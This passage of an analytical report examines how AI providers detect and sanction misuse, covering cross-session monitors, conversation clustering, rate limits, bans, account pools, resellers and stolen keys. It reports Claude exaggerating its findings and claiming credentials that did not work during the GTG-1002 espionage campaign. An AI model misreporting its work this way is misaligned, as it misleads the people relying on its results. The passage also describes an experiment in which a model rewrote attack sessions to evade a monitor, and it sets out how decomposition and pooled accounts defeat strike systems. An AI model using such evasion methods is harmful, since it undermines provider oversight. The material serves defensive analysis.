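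With one prompt in 100 harmful and the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful cases, precision rose from 1.5% for prompts judged singly to 13% for the collection, but about seven of every eight flags were still wrong.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests whether a detector does better with the full history than with a selection of old messages. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attacks spread over many sessions and 28 harmless histories, half of them deliberately confusing. One detector read each session alone, another read the whole history at once, and a third read the 50 messages that a ranking program had picked as most informative. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

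He then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, disguise the attacks. It rewrote each session that the first detector had flagged until the detector no longer flagged it or six attempts had failed. The model had to keep concrete details such as web addresses and file names, but it could change the reasons given for the work, for example by presenting it as an authorized test. Of the 113 sessions, 90 evaded the detector after rewriting.

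| What the detector read | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, disguised (of 26) | False alarms on confusing harmless histories (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Whole history | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

Reading the whole history was no safer than reading one session at a time. The model missed attacks even though the histories never took up more than 15% of its working memory. In six of the disguised attacks, the detector that read sessions separately flagged at least one session, but the detector that read the whole history missed the attack. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, because a few odd sessions among dozens of apparently approved ones can pass for routine work. Reading the whole history did help with five of the 12 disguised attacks that were invisible when sessions were read one at a time.

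The selection of 50 messages did best, but it had an easier test than the first detector. The rewriter targeted only the detector that read single sessions, and an attacker who knew about the selection would target that instead. Isak and Dressman tried this on their own version, which keeps 20 messages. They repeatedly copied the messages from one session of an attack to crowd out the rest. Recall was 59% with no copying, 71% with 15 copies, 44% with 20 and 43% with 25. With only 100 attacks in the test, some of that movement is noise, but the sharp drop comes when copies of a single message could fill all 20 places. Magnet, which counts a repeated component once, kept its recall between 62% and 73%.

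The two papers also differ on what to read. Azarafrooz argues for examining users' requests, because an attacker's plan appears there before anything has happened. Isak and Dressman reply that requests are easy to disguise and finished products are much harder. The rewriting test supports them, since changing the stated purpose hid many attacks even though their concrete details stayed the same. But Magnet was not tested this way, and CSTM-Bench is small, comes from a single author at a security company, Intrinsec AI, and uses one family of models.

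A correct flag can also come too late. Pramod and colleagues studied this within single conversations, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. They gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. Their best monitors separated decomposition attacks from harmless work very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 set-ups were poor at raising the alarm at the right moment. A provider that acts on an early alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong yet, but if the alarm is late, the attacker may lose his account only after he has what he came for. Magnet's threshold involves the same choice, because at 75% the attacker already has three of the four components when the provider acts.

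### Finding many conversations that are alike

Magnet would have had little to count in the dating-app fraud, because each conversation supplied the same thing. A provider can find such misuse by grouping conversations and looking for groups that are unusually large or uniform. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this and other purposes.

Clio first has a model answer a short question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, without including private details. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the answers using a standard method called k-means. Another model gives each group a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the groups from broad subjects to narrow ones. An analyst can browse the groups, colour them by growth or safety-classifier score, and pick out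 those that look suspicious without reading any conversation.

Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Although a single request for a web page full of keywords is not unusual, thousands of near-identical requests from different accounts suggest a single operator.

Grouping conversations is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right subject. However, that test measured only sorting by topic, and Brown and colleagues object that the work on Clio doesn't quantify how well it exposes abuse. The spam network shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show how many such networks the method misses.

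Clio's privacy protections also determine what it can find. Models remove private details when they summarize conversations and again when they summarize groups of conversations, and a final check deletes any group whose description still contains them. Clio also discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives the example of dropping groups with fewer than 50 chats.

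That rule protects a person whose unusual problem would otherwise form their own group, but it also protects an attacker who works alone. Clio is suited to finding many accounts that do the same thing, and Magnet to finding one account that does many different things. The attacker who divided four components between two accounts would escape both, because he used too few accounts for Clio and put too few components on each for Magnet.

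### What the provider has to store

Every method in this section depends on a record of what customers did earlier, which can include conversations about illnesses, debts, legal trouble and their employers' secrets. To find a small number of attackers, a provider has to keep and analyse everyone's conversations. Thieves can steal this record, courts can demand it, and the company can find other uses for it. Tamkin and colleagues discuss how others might misuse a system like Clio. They also concede that its written summaries make formal privacy guarantees hard to apply, so they rely on tests instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final groups contained private information.

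Anthropic reports that investigators searched stored records of 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts. Some had notable potential for harm, but most were ordinary civilian science. The search would have been impossible without the records, but investigators also had to examine the work of many scientists who had done nothing dangerous.

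The methods differ in how much data the provider must keep. A detector that reads whole histories needs every conversation. Brown and colleagues' detector needs 30 prompts per user, though these are chosen because they look the worst. Magnet could in principle work from its string of ones and zeros alone, which would let the provider delete the text. That would expose far less user data, but a reviewer would have no conversation to check before acting on a flag, and the provider could not search old sessions when experts added a new attack to the list.

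Detection also depends on how long the provider keeps its records. If a provider deleted all conversations after 30 days, along with anything derived from them, and an attacker obtained one component every three weeks, the provider would never have more than two of the four components on file at once. Keeping flagged conversations for longer than the rest helps against someone who repeatedly sends requests that look harmful, but it does little against a decomposition attack, because the conversations that matter were never flagged.

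Business customers often want stronger guarantees than individuals do, such as zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to store their requests and answers after processing them. The results published by Tamkin and colleagues exclude all business use, including everything sent through the API, as well as customers with zero retention. Companies have good reasons to ask for such terms, but customers who build products on the API can also generate enormous traffic. The dating-app studio was one such customer and got its access through resellers.

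One of the biology cases in Anthropic's report shows how an attacker can use such an exemption. A platform served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and some of them had links to military institutions. It passed their requests through servers in the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. The investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

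A classifier can still block a dangerous answer on such a service, since that needs no stored history. But the provider cannot connect today's request with last month's, so if an exempt customer splits a project into harmless-looking requests, the provider has no record from which to piece it together. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require at least basic data retention, along with checks on the user's identity and the institution behind the work.

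## Choosing between blocking, rate limits, suspension and bans

Once a provider has evidence against an account, closing the account is one of several options. A mild response does little harm to an innocent person, so a provider can use it on weak evidence. But it is also only a small setback for an attacker, who may learn something about the safeguards from it. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

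| Response | What an attacker loses | What he learns | What an innocent user suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or block an answer | One answer | Which wording failed | A legitimate question goes unanswered |
| Slow down replies or cap requests | Time | How large the cap is | Waiting and interrupted work |
| Switch to a weaker model | The stronger model's help | That a classifier fired, if he can see the switch | Worse answers, perhaps without knowing it |
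| Restrict features | One model or tool | Which activity the provider objects to | Loss of that tool |
| Suspend the account | Access for hours or days | That the provider suspects him | Work stops until the suspension ends |
| Ban the account | The price of a replacement and any work stored there | How long an account lasts | Loss of the account unless an appeal succeeds |
| Ban the organisation | Every account under it | That the provider treats the accounts as one | Colleagues lose access too |

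### What the milder responses give away

An attacker can learn from a refusal within seconds and adjust the next request. Some of the help providers offer honest users is also useful to attackers. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people whose answers the company has withheld to ask for something narrower and, in security work, to leave out unnecessary exploit details. This is sensible advice for a network administrator, but an attacker using a decomposition attack also asks for narrower, more innocent-looking pieces.

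Delaying an answer reveals less than blocking it. Users normally see an answer appear as the model writes it, but OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company can hold the answer back from a user who may be breaking the rules until extra checks have finished. If the answer passes, the user has lost only a little time, so a delay is a reasonable response when the provider is unsure that a flag is correct.

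Switching to a weaker model is a compromise between answering and refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 5, which is capable but can give a malicious user less help. The user still gets an answer, so a mistaken flag harms him less than a refusal would. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's blog post (Vaughan, 2026), reports that in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the older GPT-5.2 until the user joined a vetted-access programme or the restriction lapsed.

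A provider must also decide whether to tell the user about the switch. An attacker can't learn from a hidden switch and may waste days on poor answers. But an honest user who gets the same poor answers has no reason to appeal and may blame his own work. Anthropic initially hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. After a backlash in June 2026, ClaudeDevs announced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that users would see every switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Visible switches make it easy to experiment. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* tells users they can switch back, and that editing the earlier message before retrying often helps.

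Restricting one capability leaves the rest of the account usable. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporarily withdrawing access to the company's most capable cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. The user receives an error code that names the cyber policy, and can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. A week without these models may barely inconvenience a criminal who has other accounts, but a security consultant with a contract to finish could lose a client.

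For API customers, the provider must also choose between restricting a whole organisation and blocking one of its users. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk biological or chemical requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. This delay gives an honest developer time to find the customer responsible, but also lets a dishonest one prepare new accounts. If the developer uses safety identifiers, OpenAI can block one person instead. However, it says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block on one person may last longer than a mistaken restriction on an organisation.

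### What a rate limit can and cannot price

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given period. If the cap is L requests a day, someone with N accounts can send N·L. To send R requests within T days he needs

N = R/(L·T)

accounts, rounded up. If each account costs c, the accounts together cost him about c·R/(L·T).

Suppose a provider caps each account at 1,000 requests a day, accounts cost $20 each, and a company wants a million answers for illicit distillation, the covert collection of one model's answers to train another. The company would need 1,000 days with one account, but only ten days with 100 accounts, which would cost $2,000, or a fifth of a cent per answer. Halving the cap would double the number of accounts needed to finish in ten days. At one request per message, the dating-app studio's 2.36 million messages in two weeks would have required 169 accounts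 under the original cap, at a cost of about $3,400.

The cap barely slows an attacker who needs only a few good answers. If 5% of harmful requests succeed, he needs 20 requests on average for each success, so a cap of 1,000 requests a day allows about 50 successes per account. To slow him down, the provider would have to set the cap below 20 requests a day, which would also cut off a student revising for an exam. Even with a cap of five, he could make 20 requests by waiting four days or using four accounts. A rate limit therefore restricts heavy use, whether or not that use is harmful.

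It also limits what an attacker can do before a ban. If closing an account takes D days from its first harmful request, he can send at most L·D requests from it in that time, so each success costs him at least

c/(s·L·D)

in accounts, on average. With c = $20, s = 5% and a one-day delay, that minimum is 40 cents at 1,000 requests a day and $20 at 20 a day. A low cap on new accounts can therefore buy reviewers time, though it also burdens every honest newcomer.

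### Banning at once or watching first

An immediate ban prevents further harm through the account, but the attacker then knows that the provider has noticed him. If he has other accounts, he can move his work to them before investigators know they exist. Leaving the account open for a while may let the provider identify his targets, methods and other accounts.

Delaying a ban after detection can make attacks much cheaper. In the earlier example with $20 accounts and a 20% chance of a ban per request, an account lasts five requests on average and each success costs the attacker $80. If the provider lets the attacker send 95 more requests before it closes the account, the account handles 100 requests and yields five successes on average, so each success costs $4. The attacker would pay the same per success if the chance of an immediate ban were 1% per request, even though the provider still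 detects him as quickly as before.

Closing many accounts together may not make up the difference. To bring the cost of those five successes back to $80 each, the provider would have to close 20 accounts, worth $400 in total, and the other 19 would have to be unused. If the attacker had used all 20 as heavily as the first, they would have yielded 100 successes, still at $4 each.

The case for watching therefore rests on benefits this calculation leaves out. Investigators can warn victims, gather evidence for the police and train classifiers to recognize the attacker's next accounts. The provider can also reduce the harm while it watches by blocking some answers. If this cut the success rate of the extra 95 requests from 5% to 0.25%, the account would yield about half a success in total, at roughly $41 per success. But a sudden run of refusals or visible model switches might still alert the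 attacker.

### Ten days with GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in a system that broke attacks into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This hid the campaign long enough for it to get started, but its sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

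Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists investigation and attribution before bans, but in this case Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, while it was still working out the extent of the operation. The case is therefore an example of rolling bans, not of a provider deliberately leaving every account open.

Anthropic learned much more in those ten days than it could have from a single flagged request. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details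 that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

Even a short wait matters because the attack was so fast. At its peak, the system made several requests a second. At two a second, the 95 extra requests in the cost example would take less than 50 seconds, and a human reviewer would still be reading the first one when they finished. Anthropic says Claude needed two to six hours for one data theft, from logging in to a victim's database to summarizing what it had taken. If the account had stayed open for one more day, the attacker would have had time for at least four such thefts.

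Anthropic does not say how many accounts it banned, how long each had been active or whether any of the intrusions happened after the first detection. Its investigation uncovered victims, but without these details it is unclear whether closing the first account immediately and investigating from stored records would have uncovered as many. The group was state-backed and could easily afford replacement accounts. It had more to lose from having its methods and targets exposed, and exposing them required the investigation.

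### Researchers and companies that lost access

Security researchers are especially likely to be sanctioned by mistake. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from Codex users whose requests triggered the classifier with words such as "token", "scan" or "vulnerability". They reported that a flag from one session affected later, unrelated sessions, and that logging out did not clear it. Sometimes the same accounts could not complete the verification meant to restore their access. These complaints cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is, because users who have no trouble rarely file a report.

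OpenAI concedes in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work" and offers its vetted-access programme as a remedy. In *Cyber Safety*, the company says it planned to move away from account-level checks and expected to affect only a very small portion of traffic, though that can still be a large part of one researcher's work. According to Vaughan, false positives were still an issue in August 2026.

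Anthropic openly accepts some disruption to legitimate users. It tells cybersecurity users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to expect frequent switches to weaker models, and it does not currently recommend either model for professional biology research or drug development. It justifies the biology restrictions by citing the possibility of catastrophic misuse. Legitimate security workers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program.

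Mistakenly banning a whole organisation does more damage at once than mistakenly banning one user. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the notice cited a policy violation without naming the rule, and that Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. Belo's Patricio Molina complained on X, and the company regained access after 15 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that the suspension was a false positive. It is unclear whether the appeal or the publicity led Anthropic to restore the accounts.

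Less prominent customers may wait longer. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, on the forum Hacker News, a user called alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company lost access one Monday, with no warning even to the account's administrators. A day after submitting the form, the company was still waiting for a reply. This account comes from one employee and is unverified. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* relays another unconfirmed report that a suspended company's API keys kept working and it still received a renewal bill. If that is right, the ban locked out the administrators who could have checked for misuse but left the API open to anyone with a key.

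The same article cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent software OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity and reinstated him within hours, after the case drew public attention. An Anthropic engineer replied that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw, but did not explain the suspension.

### What the appeal figures show

Anecdotes like these cannot show how often a ban is wrong. The best public figures come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the number it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes the figures from the hub's February and August 2025 editions. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

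| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the latest period, appeals grew about as fast as bans, but reversals grew 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more carefully or more leniently. The reasons for bans may also have changed. The totals include people who used Claude from an unsupported country as well as those who tried to misuse it, and Anthropic does not break the figures down by reason.

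The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires further reports, but they are poorly suited to this question. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and the counts are in separate templates rather than the overview. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company may record several actions for one piece of content and classifies warnings as suspensions, so its suspension count can include people who never lost access. The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests and child-safety reports, but not total bans or appeals.

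Google's figures under the same law mostly concern other kinds of decision. Maynard found in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube and 90.3% for Google Shopping, while Google Search disclosed no outcomes for 17.8 million complaints. The difference between Google's services shows how much a reversal rate depends on what people are appealing, so the closeness of Anthropic's 10.6% to YouTube's rate is not evidence that the two companies are equally accurate.

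Outside reviewers could check the companies' judgments, but they need evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes with social media platforms, reported in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed to review the decision. An AI provider that deletes conversations to protect privacy might also be unable to provide it.

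Appeals also come from an unrepresentative group. About 96% of the accounts banned in early 2026 had no matching appeal. Many presumably belonged to people who knew why they were banned, and an attacker with 100 throwaway accounts can add 100 bans to the total without appealing any of them. But an innocent person with a free account may also find it easier to open another than to fill in a form. A reversal doesn't prove that the ban was a mistake, because reviewers can reinstate a persuasive attacker, and they can also reject an honest customer's appeal. The figures also leave out anyone who was moved to a weaker model for a week but kept their account.

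The possible error rates range widely. If the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned about 0.4% of the accounts it closed in the first half of 2026. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the rate was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. A careful review of 1,000 randomly chosen bans would show which estimate is closer, since it would find about four mistakes in the first case and about 106 in the second.

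## How attackers return with fresh, pooled and stolen accounts

After a ban, an attacker can open new accounts, rent access from a proxy service (a reseller that passes its customers' requests to a provider through accounts it controls), or use someone else's account. His choice determines the replacement cost, which is c in the formula c·p/s for the account cost of a success. It also determines who is harmed by the next ban, which is often someone other than the attacker.

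### Opening new accounts

The operator of the biology platform that hid its requests behind a zero-retention service regained access within days of Anthropic's bans in May 2026. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The platform had also begun using other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would probably refuse.

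Attackers no longer need to open such accounts by hand. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes organised systems for registering and pooling accounts. One China-linked group tried to use a publicly available program meant to automate the whole process of opening premium accounts. Another combined accounts from several AI providers and shared their cost. According to the report, a ready supply of accounts insulates attackers from bans. It gives no figures for how many accounts these groups obtained or how long the accounts lasted, so it is better evidence of the attackers' methods than of their success.

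Some fresh accounts are worth more than they cost to open. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a reseller that runs on the $100 credits a cloud company gives new customers. If an account costs $20 to open and comes with $100 of usage that the attacker would otherwise have to buy, each new account leaves him $80 better off. A ban then costs him only his unspent credit.

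Opening accounts in bulk leaves traces. Kirk, who works for the login-security company Okta, reports that an AI video company with a free trial received more than 105,000 suspicious sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address. But an attacker who needs only a few accounts leaves far fewer traces. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake political news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, which is three or four per account.

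Attackers' accounts can also be months old before the misuse begins. A team in Russia that used Claude to write software for attack drones created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, but began the operation only in mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The team may not have planned the delay, but any low limit on new accounts that ended after a few months would no longer have applied to its accounts by May.

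### Returning under the same name

Some attackers are easy to recognise when they return because their work depends on a public identity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of Stop News, an influence operation from Russia (a campaign to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it) that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024. The operators, who appeared to work for a marketing company, later used another set of ChatGPT accounts to write for websites posing as the same news outlets in Africa and Britain.

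The operators generated far fewer images with OpenAI's models than before and instead had ChatGPT write scripts for short news videos, apparently produced with other companies' tools. But they kept their old brands, which helped connect the new accounts to the operation OpenAI had already banned. Dropping the brands would have hidden the link but lost them their audience, which was small. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

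A banned attacker can also move to another provider. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to the people behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It is unclear whether the ban prompted the move, because they may have been using both companies' models all along. A new provider has no record of earlier strikes, so a ban by one company may set such an attacker back only by the difference in quality between the two models.

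An operation can also continue without replacing its banned accounts. OpenAI banned a small network, probably of Chinese origin, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong. Some of its X accounts kept posting after the ban, and the Philippine news site Philstar later found them independently.

### How a pool keeps each account's record short

An attacker can start using his next account before the current one is banned. In an account pool, one operator rotates requests among many accounts so that each carries a small part of the traffic. This can defeat a strike system even if the classifier flags his requests as often as before, because the flags are spread across the accounts.

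Suppose a provider bans an account at its tenth strike, and 5% of an attacker's requests earn a strike. An account then lasts 200 requests on average. If the attacker uses one account at a time, he goes through about five accounts over 1,000 requests. If he instead spreads the 1,000 requests evenly over ten accounts, each gets five strikes on average and has only about a 3% chance of reaching ten, so he has about a three-in-four chance of sending all the requests without losing an account.

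Whether the attacker can reuse his pool of accounts depends on how long strikes stay on the record. If they never expire, a second job of the same size would bring the average to ten strikes per account, and the provider would ban about half the pool. If they expire after a month, he can do the same job every month with much the same accounts. But honest users in sensitive professions need strikes to expire, because otherwise a few wrong flags a year would eventually get them banned.

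Attackers can also divide work by subject across a pool of accounts. OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose Korean-language operators were trying to develop malware. Each account seemed to be used for its own kind of task, such as converting browser extensions or setting up private networks. A detector like Magnet would have found only one part of the project on each account. But many of the accounts were active within the same narrow periods, a link that a provider can see only by comparing accounts with one another.

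### Renting access from a reseller

An attacker who uses a proxy service doesn't need to open any accounts. Kirk found access advertised below standard subscription prices, sometimes by 70–90%. When the provider bans one of the service's accounts, the service can send the attacker's requests through another, and the attacker may not notice. One service had nearly 900 active users. If it lost a $20 account and spread the cost among them, each would pay about two cents.

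Pooled accounts also make the provider's records harder to interpret. Anthropic describes one new account, created from a random email address, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm, and the proposal involved weakening a virus. But the drafting took about an hour, so a ban the next day would have come too late to prevent it.

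When a dozen customers share an account, all their strikes go on one record. A harmless customer can lose access because of a stranger's requests, while the stranger moves to the service's next account. In this case, the technical trace led to the reseller, whose logins used the same proxies as an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic's information about the customer came from the grant application.

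Renting is risky because the customer has to trust someone who is already deceiving the provider. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude that was really access to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Another underground service claimed to have its own AI but relied on commercial models, according to a TechAfrica News (2026) summary of an earlier Google report. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. An attacker who rents access to hide from the provider therefore shows all his requests to a reseller who may copy them. Bans can impose this risk indirectly by pushing people towards such resellers.

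### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest documented pools of accounts collected model answers for illicit distillation. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese companies. Anthropic competes with them, based its findings on account records that outsiders cannot check, and included no replies from the companies.

According to Anthropic, the largest campaign came from operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before answering, then turned the results into training material for Qwen. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

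The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. The speed of the switch suggests that the second pool was ready before the ban. If so, the ban interrupted the operators only briefly and did not force them to obtain new accounts. Anthropic does not give the size of the second pool or say how much traffic fell during the switch.

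The accounts may have been a minor expense. Suppose, for illustration, that the second pool was as large as the first and each account cost $20. The two pools would then have cost $200,000, or about 0.13 cents per exchange. To raise that to one cent, Anthropic would have had to close each account after 2,000 exchanges, or a little over two days at the campaign's peak rate. Accounts for the whole campaign would then have cost about $1.5 million, still a modest sum for a company the size of Alibaba.

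The report gives enough detail to estimate traffic per account for four of the companies. The other three named in the table are Zhipu (which makes the GLM models), Xiaomi (an electronics company) and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models). The last column is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, all traffic | over 3 million | 10 days | 273 | about 1,100 |
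| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 day | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning of extracted reasoning | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | under 6 |

These averages are rough, because Anthropic may not have meant each total to match exactly the accounts listed beside it. Zhipu appears twice because its 273 accounts may have carried all its traffic or only part of it. Moonshot's total for May to July was over 23 million exchanges, and if the same 5,380 accounts carried all of them, the average would be closer to 50 a day than to six. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also passed on requests from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, so the pools did not always belong to a single customer.

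Even so, the differences matter for detection. An account with 860 exchanges a day averages one every 100 seconds around the clock. No one types that steadily, although a company's customer-service bot might send far more. An account with six exchanges a day, or even 50, looks like one person at work. A cap of 1,000 requests a day would have affected the average account only in the first row.

The content of the requests is another clue, though it is more useful in some campaigns than in others. Alibaba's fixed instruction appeared in every request in its pipeline, so a system that groups similar conversations could have detected it however few requests each account sent. Moonshot's relayed traffic was harder to recognise because ordinary users had written the requests, which were as varied as any other users' requests. Anthropic says Moonshot silently passed its own customers' questions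 to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers thought they were using Kimi.

Under this arrangement, bans also could not affect the people asking the questions. One user, whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data on a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user had no Claude account and did not know that Claude was involved. If Anthropic had banned the account that carried the request, Moonshot or its proxy service would have lost one account out of thousands.

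Safeguards that made answers less useful seem to have affected Zhipu more than bans did. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In the cost formula, lowering s, the chance that a request succeeds, made Zhipu change its target. Alibaba's operators, by contrast, responded to the loss of a pool of accounts by using the next one.

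Other providers face campaigns on a similar scale. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google now regularly finds coordinated campaigns to distill its models, some with more than 100 million prompts. Google forbids distillation in its terms of service and calls it a form of intellectual property theft. The attackers also used proxies, fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials.

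### Using someone else's key

Attackers mainly steal access in the form of API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use an account, and session tokens, which are data that keep a browser logged in. Anyone with a copy of either can usually use the account without its password. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the access, run his own work at the owner's expense, and have his activity appear under the owner's name.

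The thief pays nothing for the usage, but the owner's losses can be large. Kirk describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he had never authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and contained the fraud.

In the cases Anthropic describes, attackers used stolen AI keys for weeks. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, took keys from several of the organisations they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack others, compromising a French retail chain, probing an identity platform and continuing an attack on a nonprofit. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. He targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

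Another criminal stole keys from a company that sells AI services and automatically switched to using them for his attacks. Within about four days, a follow-on campaign from the same infrastructure had targeted roughly 30 AI companies. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Anthropic stresses that in these cases the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and did not break into its own.

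A correct flag on a stolen account can still lead to an unjust ban. The classifier may be right that the requests are helping a criminal break into a retailer, and the account may have dozens of past violations, but a ban punishes the company whose key was stolen. The classifier's precision does not measure this mistake, because the flag itself is correct.

The provider can cancel only the stolen key, but any product that depends on it then stops working until the victim replaces it. Banning the whole organisation, as Anthropic mistakenly did to Belo, would also cut off every employee. Either response has almost the same effect on the thief, who loses a key he did not pay for and needs another. Leaving the key active while investigators watch would spare the victim the interruption but increase the bill and perhaps the number of other victims.

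Replacement keys seem to be plentiful. Kirk's team examined data that thieves had collected from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. Many of the tokens came from general logins to companies such as Google and Microsoft, so not all would give access to an AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other groups. A thief whose key stops working may therefore be able to buy another instead of stealing one.

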